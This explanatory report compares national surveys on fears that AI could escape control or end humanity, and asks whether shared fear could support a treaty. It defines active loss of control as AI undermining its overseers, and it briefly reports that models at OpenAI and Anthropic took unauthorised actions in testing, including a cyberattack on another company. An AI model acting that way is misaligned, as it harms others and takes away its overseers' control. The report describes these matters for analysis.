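# Public opinion across countries on catastrophic AI risk, and whether it could support international agreement

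## What do these surveys measure, and why might they matter for agreement?

Governments, universities, polling companies and campaign groups in many countries ask people whether artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, cause a catastrophe or end humanity. These surveys have become common since 2023. The answers matter for diplomacy because such a danger would cross borders, so no government could protect its citizens from it by national law alone.

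People in different countries disagree a good deal about what AI is good for, but they may disagree less about which outcomes they most want to avoid. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* covered nine countries in August 2025. The share of adults who expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI ranged from 25% to 49%, while the share who put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction ranged from 9% to 16%. The range for extinction is much narrower, but the answers might be just as similar if people in all nine countries had barely thought about the question.

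### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of human control, up to extinction. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off powerful AI systems. AI could contribute to millions of deaths without any loss of control, for example if a terrorist group used it to design a biological weapon and the system did exactly what the group wanted. People could also lose control of AI without anyone dying, at least at first.

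Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside of anyone's control, with recovery either extremely costly or impossible. They separate an active form, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from a passive form, in which people hand so many decisions to AI that their control drains away, and they concentrate on the active form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, went through the definitions in use and found no common one. They proposed three degrees instead, according to how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop:

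- "deviation", which does some harm but which people can contain fairly easily
- "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and which people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost
- "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction

Someone who tells a pollster they worry about humans losing control of AI could mean any of these, even something as minor as a chatbot ignoring an instruction.

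Bengio and colleagues treat everyday worries about AI, such as lost jobs and AI-made propaganda, separately from loss of control. The distinction matters for treaties because a government can retrain workers or police false news at least partly on its own, but can do much less about a system that another country has released. Survey respondents don't always separate these worries. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe a South African businessman who was proud of ChatGPT as the "15th employee" in his company, uneasy about jobs in his country, and afraid that "this thing is gonna kill us".

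None of these surveys can show how large the risk is. Experts disagree about it. Some think extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time could not cause loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of abilities and tendencies such as deception and self-copying, and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and covers systems only up to mid-2025.

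Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that, by September 2026, models under internal testing at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. People could still stop the systems, so these incidents fell well short of strict loss of control, but they gave the public something concrete to fear.

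### How pollsters compare countries

Cross-national surveys can draw respondents from a probability sample or an online panel. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, as when a pollster draws home addresses or telephone numbers at random. An online panel is a pool of people who have volunteered to take surveys. Many probability samples also answer online, so the difference is whether the pollster selected the respondents or they volunteered. Even a good probability sample falls a little short of the ideal. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults* points out that the pollster knows the chance of drawing each address, but not the chance that the person living there will agree to take part.

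Most AI surveys have not reached that standard. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) examined how respondents were recruited in 112 studies from a database covering 2014 to 2023. Only 18% used probability samples. Another 39% recruited online and made some correction to match the population, and 43% recruited online with no correction.

Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. If young men make up 10% of a country's adults but 5% of the sample, each young man's answer counts twice. This works when young men who join panels think like young men who don't. That is a risky assumption for surveys about AI, because everyone on an online panel uses the internet, and internet use is probably closely related to people's views on AI. Gallup advises against online panels for any topic closely tied to internet access. The problem is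 worse in countries where much of the population is offline, because an online panel there leaves out the people whose views differ most from those of city-dwellers with internet access.

*The Accuracy of Measurements* compared several kinds of American survey on 50 measures for which the true figures were available. Probability samples were the most accurate, whether the interviews took place by telephone or online, and volunteer panels were the least accurate. Ripberger, in *Sampling II*, notes that volunteer panels are weakest at estimating how many people hold a view, somewhat better at showing which views go together, and better still in experiments, where the researcher assigns people at random to different versions of a question. Comparing countries by the share of people who fear AI requires the kind of estimate at which these panels are weakest. The comparison can still be valid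 if panels err in the same direction and by the same amount in every country, but we can't assume that they do.

Survey results also vary by chance. If a pollster draws n people at random and a share p of them give some answer, the margin of error at the customary 95% level is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,100 people, that is 3 percentage points when half give the answer and 1.8 points when a tenth do. For the difference between two countries with samples of that size, the margin is a little over 4 points when the shares are near 50%. Chance also widens the gap between the countries with the highest and lowest shares. If opinion were split evenly in each of nine countries, samples of that size would still show a gap of about 4.5 points on average. Small differences between national figures therefore mean very little, and weighting usually makes the real margin wider.

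This formula assumes random selection, which volunteer panels don't have. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, long held that a margin of sampling error for such a panel is "misleading", and *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) repeated that judgement to its members in May. Since 2015, AAPOR has allowed pollsters to publish measures of precision for these samples if they describe the statistical model behind them in detail (AAPOR, 2016). An online poll that reports "plus or minus 3 points" without such a description deserves some suspicion.

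Translating survey questions creates difficulties that no formula can measure. Before surveying people in more than 140 countries about AI in 2026, Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho report that an abstract definition of AI (computers doing what usually takes human thinking) confused people more than it helped them. Participants mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots. Gallup therefore defined AI by its common uses, named tools familiar in each country, and skipped the attitude questions for people who had never heard of AI. These choices are sensible, but the last one makes countries harder to compare, because a percentage of those who have heard of AI is not a percentage of all adults, and the two differ most where the fewest people have heard of AI.

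Pollsters also reach people in different ways. For its 2025 survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center interviewed people by phone in 13 countries, mostly European, and face to face in ten others, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. It used panels in Australia and the United States. People may admit less to an interviewer in person than on a screen, so some of the apparent difference between Sweden and Kenya could come from the interview method.

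Even a perfect sample would not show how much weight to give people's answers. Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of the questions in the public surveys they examined were about what people know or believe about AI, 4% about what they feel and 7% about what they do. Few questions therefore address salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, not which side they take.

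### Where the questions came from

Pollsters were asking about extinction before AI companies said much about it in public. In the spring of 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 14 April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans similar questions, including how likely they thought extinction was within 10 and within 50 years.

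The most widely circulated wording is the extinction statement, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors from Chinese universities; leaders from Meta had not signed. The organisers kept the statement short deliberately. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which they wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might "open up discussion". Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk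 of extinction from AI*, reported that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

Five months later, the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* asked people in nine countries whether they agreed with the extinction statement. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation hired the company Deltapoll to run the survey ahead of the first AI Safety Summit, which the government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Deltapoll surveyed between 1,090 and 1,164 adults in each country, all online, over five days in October. The statement was written for experts to sign, and it is an awkward question for the public because people can agree with it without giving anything up or committing to any particular rule.

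Public attention stayed modest for years afterwards, then jumped. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote online that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares that with 6.1 million for a very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

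Lichtenberg is wary of reading much into the numbers. He cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it can make agreement look wider than it is. Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the extinction story one that the AI industry itself has imposed. Timing also complicates comparisons between countries, since a poll from August 2026 in one country and a poll from late September in another may differ because of the weeks between them.

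### From shared fear to a treaty

The case for taking these surveys seriously in diplomacy runs through four steps:

1. Publics in many countries fear the same catastrophic outcomes from AI.
2. They agree more about those outcomes than about AI's benefits.
3. Shared fear becomes support for joint rules.
4. That support makes agreement between governments more likely.

Public views on AI's benefits matter because they affect bargaining between governments. A general treaty on AI would have to settle which uses are worth having, and publics that want different things from AI would push their governments toward different positions. A narrow treaty against the worst outcomes could avoid that dispute. The case for a narrow treaty depends on convergence on catastrophe, meaning that similar shares of people in different countries give a given answer about it.

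Countries can have similar levels of fear without having much of it. If a tenth of the people in every country feared extinction, the countries would agree almost perfectly, but there would be little public fear to support a treaty. Alternatively, large majorities everywhere might be afraid while countries differed no more about AI's benefits than about catastrophe. A treaty might still be feasible then, but a narrow one would no longer have a special advantage. The same percentage can also reflect different fears, if people in one country picture a rogue machine and people in another picture a rival army's weapons.

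Fear of AI can make people want their own side to develop it first, rather than want joint rules. Coxon described this among experts. He wrote that staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. A voter could reason the same way about a rival state. People who want rules may also disagree about what those rules should be. On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that people on the left and right were calling for regulation but agreed little on what it should be.

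Even if publics in different countries supported the same rules, their governments might not act, because they doubt that a rival would comply or because an industry they depend on objects. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* argues that something like this has already happened in Europe, where publics want regulation and institutions have yet to act. Where leaders don't face competitive elections, public opinion reaches policy by other routes, if at all. Governments can also act without much public pressure. On 9 September 2026, Ramkumar called a deal between the United States and China "a long shot"; later that month, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) reported that the two countries had begun a dialogue on AI. That dialogue is far from a deal, and its timing alone doesn't show that public alarm produced it.

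Sceptics reject the whole chain of reasoning from survey results to international agreement, for one of two reasons. Some think publics differ too much. Dreksler and colleagues call the differences between countries "stark" and warn against applying findings from North America and Europe to other regions. Others think people care too little. Dreksler and colleagues lend this view some support too, cautioning that an opinion about AI does not show how likely it is to affect someone's political behaviour. A person can agree that preventing extinction should be a global priority and still vote based on housing prices. Better comparisons between countries could address the first objection but not the second, which depends on what people would give up, or vote for, to get the rules they say they want.

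## How many people fear that AI could escape control or end humanity?

Between about a tenth and two-thirds of people in a country give answers that could count as fear of AI ending humanity, depending on how pollsters phrase the question. Few choose AI when asked for the most likely causes of human extinction. About half agree that the risk from AI should be a global priority, and around six in ten call the risk at least moderate. These figures come from different questions, years and countries, so averaging them would mean little. It makes more sense to compare countries where people answered the same question at about the same time.

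### A baseline from 2023

In an October 2023 survey for the British government, Deltapoll asked the same questions in nine countries: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, agreement with the extinction statement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country.

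In all nine countries, people who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by at least three to one, but many took no side. In Germany, 40% agreed and at most 13% disagreed, which leaves at least 47% who did neither. The same subtraction gives at least 31% in South Korea. The Centre describes the result as "broad agreement", which is generous for Germany, where more people took no side than agreed. Few people in any of the countries rejected the idea that preventing extinction should be a priority, but that is a weaker finding than widespread fear.

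In its summary of the results, the Centre quotes the statement as "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority", without the words "from AI". That may just be a slip in the summary, and respondents were in any case answering a survey about AI. But if they did see the shorter version, some may have been agreeing that extinction in general is worth preventing.

Deltapoll also asked about worry, and in nearly all nine countries more than half of respondents were worried about humans losing control of AI, about AI helping someone design a biological weapon, and about cyberattacks that use AI. Dreksler and colleagues give the figures for two of the countries. In the United States, 63% were fairly or very worried about losing control of AI systems that seek power, compared with 68% for biological weapons and 69% for attacks on critical infrastructure. The British figures were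 similar, at 61%, 67% and 70%. Losing control came last in both countries, but not by much, and people can worry about cyberattacks without having a theory of what advanced AI might do.

A larger share of Britons and Americans worried about losing control of AI than agreed with the extinction statement in any of the nine countries. That makes sense, since loss of control includes far milder outcomes than extinction. Dreksler and colleagues note that such questions rarely make clear whether people are reporting how worried they are given the chance they assign to the event, or how worried they would be if it happened. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at one in a thousand and someone who thinks it probable could both honestly answer "very worried".

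Safeguards drew more support than the extinction statement. Between 59% (Japan) and 76% (the UK and Singapore) agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI for safety. Even Japan's 59% is above the 56% who agreed with the extinction statement in South Korea, so in every country more people wanted testing than endorsed the statement. Evidently, some people who don't fear extinction still want AI tested. Only 6% in the UK and 7% in the US opposed testing.

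Support for a government-backed institute to do the testing was a little lower, ranging from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy. Britons and Americans were almost equally worried about losing control of AI, yet 62% of Britons supported the institute, compared with 52% of Americans. Dreksler and colleagues describe it as an international institute, which may have put some Americans off. Americans also trusted technology companies somewhat more to make AI safe (48%, against 42% in Britain), so they may have seen less need for a public body.

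Deltapoll also asked respondents to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. In Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US, the largest group thought the risks were greater. In Italy, Singapore and South Korea, the largest group thought the benefits were greater. South Korea therefore had the highest agreement with the extinction statement even though its public leaned towards benefits, while Germany had the lowest agreement even though its public leaned towards risks. Two countries can't establish a correlation, but they show that the extinction question doesn't simply measure dislike of AI, since a public can be hopeful about the technology and still want governments to take the worst outcome seriously. Across the nine countries, the applications people found most useful were spotting crime in surveillance footage and diagnosing illness.

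### AI beside other dangers

AI usually ranks low when surveys ask people about several dangers at once. These surveys give a better idea of its ranking than questions about AI alone, because almost any danger can sound urgent when it is the only one mentioned.

In early 2023, before the extinction statement appeared, the London polling company Public First asked people in Britain and the United States about threats over the next fifty years. Dreksler and colleagues report that 28% of Americans and 20% of Britons saw a real risk that AI could cause a breakdown of human civilisation, the lowest shares for any threat on the list. People in both countries were more concerned about a major international war, nuclear war, terrorism, climate change and a pandemic. Only 22% of Americans and 14% of Britons were "very worried" about AI. After reviewing this and a few older surveys, Dreksler and colleagues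 warn that we may draw overly strong conclusions from polls that measure fear of AI separately from other fears.

Most of the countries in these surveys are rich, but The Elders' *Existential threats* draws on polling in Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States. The consultancy Portland ran the poll in August 2024 for The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures that Nelson Mandela founded. It surveyed between 2,041 and 2,129 people in each country, in local languages. (The Elders give a total of 10,659 respondents, but the five national figures add up to 10,452.) Across the five countries, 60% saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 71% for pandemics and 76% for climate change. The Elders report a different measure for nuclear weapons, which 58% saw as a source of insecurity.

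That 60% doesn't measure fear of catastrophe, because respondents could call AI a threat without thinking of human extinction. In the same survey, 81% worried about automation destroying jobs and 80% feared cyberattacks that use AI. Another 29% said they knew little or nothing about AI's risks. The 60% also pools five countries, so we can't tell how alike they were. On climate change, The Elders give one national figure, 62% in the United States. The five-country figure was 76%, so the other four countries must have averaged about 80% if each country counts equally. A gap that large could also exist for AI, in either direction.

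The Elders also found that 65% wanted more international governance of AI, fewer than the 77% who backed an international treaty on pandemics. Their summary also cites other surveys, including a finding that 56% of South Koreans "believe AI is a global priority". This is probably Deltapoll's 56%, but the summary leaves out that the question was about the risk of extinction from AI. People can think that risk deserves priority without thinking AI itself does, so figures like this are worth checking against the original question.

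A year later, YouGov asked people to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Across nine Western countries, only 9% to 16% chose robots or AI. Nuclear war came first, with 53% to 65%, and was chosen more than three times as often as AI in every country.

The 84% or more of respondents who didn't choose AI did not necessarily rule out that it could end humanity. Someone who considers AI a serious danger but thinks three other threats are more likely to end humanity would leave it out, as would someone who has never thought about the matter. YouGov's question is better at showing which dangers people think of first, and in the summer of 2025 AI was not among them. People were more concerned about jobs, and in each of the nine countries at least 45% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. They also tended to think that AI was having a bad effect on peace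 and security.

Public First's survey of June 2026 suggests that AI has since moved up people's lists of concerns, though the comparison is loose because the list and the countries were different. The company polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including seven emerging economies such as Brazil, Nigeria and Vietnam. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of respondents ranked AI development among their main concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. The reasons people gave most often were job losses, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control. Many described situations in which AI "takes control". If they came up with this themselves, it is better evidence of real concern than agreement with a pollster's statement. But the ranking doesn't show how many people had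 catastrophe in mind, since it also includes people who were worried only about losing their jobs.

### The September 2026 poll

The most recent survey to ask people in several countries directly about the end of humanity is Public First's September 2026 poll for the news outlet Politico, which covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. In each country, between 55% and 65% of people rated the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity as "almost certain", "significant" or "moderate", while between 22% and 33% thought it very low or non-existent. These ranges come from a report on Politico's results by Vesti.az, an Azerbaijani news site.

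The French figure was 62.3%. Loupia (2026), in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*, notes that only Germany and Spain, among the six countries, were clearly below it. The lowest figure, 55%, must therefore belong to one of those two. The other four countries were within a few points of each other and, given the margins of error for samples of this kind, may not really differ.

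Public First interviewed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% rated that risk "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", or 63% in total. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, and about 15% gave neither kind of answer. The stated margin of error, 2.2 points, is what the formula for random sampling gives for 2,064 people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

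How frightening these numbers are depends largely on what "moderate" means. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, counts everyone who answered "moderate" or higher as having apocalyptic fears. But "moderate" is the middle of the scale and an easy choice for people who are unsure. Only 37% of Americans thought the risk was significant or nearly certain, which is remarkably high for a question about the destruction of humanity but not a majority.

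The same ambiguity makes it hard to say how much opinion has changed. In early 2023, Public First found that 28% of Americans saw a "real risk" of civilisational breakdown. In 2026, it found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, including 37% who saw a significant risk. The share has more than doubled if a moderate risk counts as a real one, but has risen by only nine points if the risk must be significant. The questions also covered different outcomes and time frames, so even the smaller increase is uncertain.

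In the United States, 17% of people thought AI almost certain to destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across all six countries. If that is a simple average of national figures, the other five countries averaged 11%. Countries can therefore have similar shares of people who see at least a moderate risk but differ more in the share who think destruction almost certain. A government looking for voters who would reward it for acting on AI might care more about the second group.

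In every country Public First surveyed, more people thought AI had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks (45.1% to 50.8%) than wanted more powerful models for the good they might do (30.6% to 39.8%). The American figures were 48% and 31%, which puts the United States at the bottom of the range for wanting more powerful models. This is a little surprising, since most of the leading AI companies are based there.

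I would not rely heavily on these answers to measure support for a slowdown. The option combined two ideas, that present AI is good enough and that development should stop or slow to reduce risk, so a person might choose it out of contentment with present AI as easily as out of fear. It is also unclear how drastic a step people thought they were choosing, since Vesti.az describes it as slowing down and both accounts of the American results call it a pause. Even so, some people who see a risk do not choose to hold back. Since 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk and 48% chose a pause, at least 15% of American adults saw such a risk and did not choose the pause.

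American voters differed more by party on whether to pause AI development than on how dangerous it is. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters, and the two groups were equally likely to call destruction almost certain. Harris's voters favored a pause over continuing to build by 58% to 28%, while Trump's were fairly evenly divided, at 44% to 40%. Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, so a majority of his voters disagreed with him about the danger.

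About half of Americans also thought that AI company leaders who say their technology could kill everyone really mean it, while 26% thought it was marketing meant to make the products look powerful. The suspicion that the industry has talked the public into this fear is therefore a minority view in the United States, but it could still be correct. People would answer in roughly this way if companies had frightened them with a story the companies didn't believe.

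Interviews in the United States began five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, and just after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on the leading American AI companies to slow development together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had endorsed the idea. These events probably affected the answers. One poll can't show whether concern is lasting or at a temporary peak, which matters because a treaty takes years to negotiate.

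### What happened in Germany

Germany offers a partial check because it was included in three multi-country surveys that asked about human extinction, and in a later poll by Bitkom, the association of German digital companies. In 2023, 40% of Germans agreed with the extinction statement. In 2025, no more than 16% put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, and in September 2026, at least 55% saw a moderate risk or worse. In Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) ("Germans want more AI safety"), published on 10 November, two months after Coxon's post, just under half of Germans feared that AI could wipe out humanity.

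These numbers vary mainly because the questions differ, so they aren't evidence of a trend. The November figure does suggest that the fear persisted after media attention faded, at least in Germany. Bitkom has no obvious reason to exaggerate it, since its members sell the technology.

The Bitkom poll also found that 92% wanted an emergency off-switch for every AI system, about twice as many as feared extinction, and that a majority still saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. As with Deltapoll's 2023 question about testing, many people who did not fear extinction supported a safeguard. An off-switch also seems to have no drawbacks, and neither question mentioned that the safeguard might slow progress or lose business to a country without one.

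### Few pollsters have asked

There is little multi-country data on public concern about AI catastrophe. The database behind Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* holds 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries. Of its 37 groups of similar questions, four cover extinction, catastrophe or loss of control, and these contain 33 questions, less than 2% of the database. On average, 49.2% of respondents expressed concern about extinction or catastrophe and 61.6% about superintelligence and loss of control, with each average covering ten countries.

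These averages are close to Deltapoll's results, perhaps because they draw largely on the same data. Very few surveys have asked such questions in so many countries, so Deltapoll's nine countries probably account for most of the ten that the averages cover. A separate group of questions, on how people perceive the risk of extinction, averaged only 28.2% and covered just two countries.

Much larger studies exist, but their headline questions are about AI in general. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* covers 47 countries, in which 68% of people were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both. The worry could be about jobs, privacy, false news or the end of the world, so we can't use the 61% figure to estimate how many people fear a catastrophe. The study also found that people in all 47 countries trusted AI's technical ability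 more than its safety, but this doesn't measure fear of catastrophe either.

The table below therefore has only six rows. It includes surveys that asked people in at least two countries about catastrophe or something close to it. The Elders' question fits least well, since a "significant threat" need not be catastrophic.

| Survey | Countries and sample | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
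| Public First, early 2023 | UK, US | Is there a real risk of AI causing a breakdown of human civilisation in the next fifty years? | US 28%, UK 20% | Dreksler and colleagues |
| Deltapoll for the UK government, 9–13 October 2023 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US; 1,090 to 1,164 adults in each, online | Agreement with the extinction statement | From 40% (Germany) to 56% (South Korea); at most 13% disagreed in any country | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
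| Same Deltapoll survey | Same nine countries | Worry about humans losing control of AI | US 63%, UK 61% fairly or very worried; over half worried in nearly all nine | Dreksler and colleagues; Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| Portland for The Elders, August 2024 | Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa, US; 2,041 to 2,129 people in each | Is AI a significant threat? | 60% across the five countries | The Elders |
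| YouGov, August 2025 | Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, US | Three likeliest causes of human extinction, from a list | Robots or AI 9% to 16%; nuclear war 53% to 65% | YouGov |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain, US; 2,064 adults in the US, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | At least moderate: 55% to 65% (US 63%, France 62.3%); very low or none: 22% to 33% | Vesti.az; The Express Tribune; Loupia |

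## What do people in China, India and other less-surveyed countries think?

Evidence on fear of AI catastrophe is thin for China and India, which together have about a third of the world's people. Chinese respondents have generally expressed less concern about AI's dangers than Americans, while young Indians have expressed about as much. People in both countries tend to be hopeful about the technology. Most of this evidence comes from students, young people or online panels, so it describes only part of each population.

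### Students and young people in China

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, asked students at China's two most prestigious universities directly about extinction. In April 2024 they questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. Only 17% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, while 64% disagreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. (The published question asks how worried students were, but the published answers run from agreement to disagreement, so it is hard to tell whether students were reporting a feeling or a judgement.)

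Corvino and Li compare this with a 2023 YouGov poll in which 44% of American adults thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Because this compares elite students in one country with a cross-section of adults in another, differences in age, education and career prospects could explain some of the gap. Among the students, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm.

The students also ranked the most likely causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023. But when the students ranked only the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy, and came third once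 Corvino and Li counted the lower places too. Many students evidently thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction but still considered this one of its more concerning risks.

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* covers young people outside the elite universities. It uses an online survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets, conducted in July and August 2025. Among respondents from Generation Z, roughly those born since 1997, 40% in the United States called the dangers of AI a "very serious" global problem, compared with 13% in China. This 27-point gap is much too large to be chance. If a fifth of the respondents in each market, or about 200 people, belonged to Generation Z, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 points.

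China's 13% was not unusual, though, since the figure was the same in Italy and 12% in Japan and Thailand. Respondents could have taken "dangers" to mean scams or lost jobs, and the 87% of young Chinese who did not choose "very serious" include those who chose "somewhat serious". GlobeScan's result is good evidence that strong concern is rarer among young people in China than in the United States, but it doesn't show much about how many young Chinese fear a catastrophe.

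Chinese institutions survey the wider population about AI. In *Cognition and Empowerment*, Yang and Zhang (2024) used surveys of urban residents that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences ran in 2019 and 2023. They studied whether people knew about AI and used it, but not what people thought of its worst outcomes.

### Political caution

Chinese respondents may also hold back what they think. Corvino and Li warn that people living under an authoritarian government may give acceptable answers for fear of the security services. Their survey was anonymous, but to be paid, students had to submit their IDs for WeChat, an app that most people in China use under an account tied to their identity, which gave nervous students some reason to be careful.

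It is harder to predict what a careful student would say about extinction. China's leaders treat AI as critical to the country's modernisation, which could make pessimism seem disloyal. But China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety five months before the survey, so concern about the risks was hardly dissent. Corvino and Li regard only their questions about government regulation and cooperation with the United States as political. Answers to both matched official preferences, with 85% of students wanting the government to regulate AI. But support for regulation is also high in the United States, so the Chinese students' answers on regulation may have been sincere.

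In GlobeScan's results, young people in Japan and Italy, who have no comparable reason to fear their governments, were about as unlikely as young people in China to call AI's dangers very serious. This rough comparison suggests that low concern doesn't need a political explanation, though politics could still have lowered the Chinese figure.

Researchers can test for this kind of caution with a list experiment. They show one random group of people a few harmless statements, show another group the same statements plus a sensitive one, and ask everyone only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it. Corvino and Li asked their questions directly, so readers can't tell sincere answers from cautious ones in their data.

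Even sincere enthusiasm can be hard to interpret. An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that outsiders can easily mistake Chinese fear of AI for optimism, because many people in China remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone may embrace AI because they fear being left behind. But that fear is about making a living, and a person could have it without thinking about extinction.

### Do 79% of Chinese people want a pause?

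The Elders report that 79% of Chinese respondents think AI development should pause. If that were accurate, public support for a pause in China would be among the highest in the world, and the case for an international agreement would look much stronger.

The figure appears in a list of findings from desk research, with no source, date or sample size. The Elders' own poll did not include China. The two Chinese surveys that asked about a pause around that time found far less support. Among the Tsinghua and Peking students, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems and 43% opposed it.

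The other survey is from April 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for such a pause. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation led by the scientist Zeng Yi, asked people in China about the letter. Corvino and Li report that 27.4% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and another 5.65% supported pausing all research on large models, which adds up to about 33%.

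Some of the second, smaller group did worry about catastrophe. According to *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), their reasons included lack of control, threats to human existence and the possibility that AI would one day enslave humanity. They also mentioned unemployment and misuse.

The 79% may be a mistake. The Elders put it under the heading "AI optimism with caution in China", but the sentence that follows contains no figure for optimism. In surveys of the time, about 80% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks (78% in a 2022 Ipsos survey and 80% among the students), so a figure for optimism could have been mistakenly attached to a claim about a pause. This is a guess, but the same list also misdescribes the South Korean result on extinction, so another error would not be surprising. Without a source, the 79% should not count as evidence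 of Chinese support for a pause.

Chinese support for safety rules is better documented. In the Center for Long-Term AI's survey, 91% of respondents wanted a framework for ethics, safety and governance to be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services. Respondents could support this requirement without wanting to stop AI development.

### Adults in six countries

The surveys of students and young people leave out most Chinese adults. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a much larger online survey of 45,135 adults across China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Respondi ran the survey between June and August 2024 and matched each sample to the population on region and social background. Respondents rated their concern about seven risks from AI, including existential risk, which was described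 as "catastrophic outcomes". They then ranked their top three.

Across the six countries, existential risk ranked fourth of the seven concerns by how many people chose it as their top one. Autonomous weapons ranked first, followed by job losses and misinformation. Fewer people chose privacy violations, biased algorithms or economic inequality.

China was in the middle of the six countries in the share of people who put existential risk first, with Britain and Japan at opposite ends. Gallego and colleagues appear to list the countries from lowest to highest, as they do the pooled results. If so, existential risk was most often the top concern in Britain, followed by the United States, China, Germany, India and Japan. Germans would also be the most likely to put autonomous weapons first, and Indians the most likely to put job losses first, both of which are plausible.

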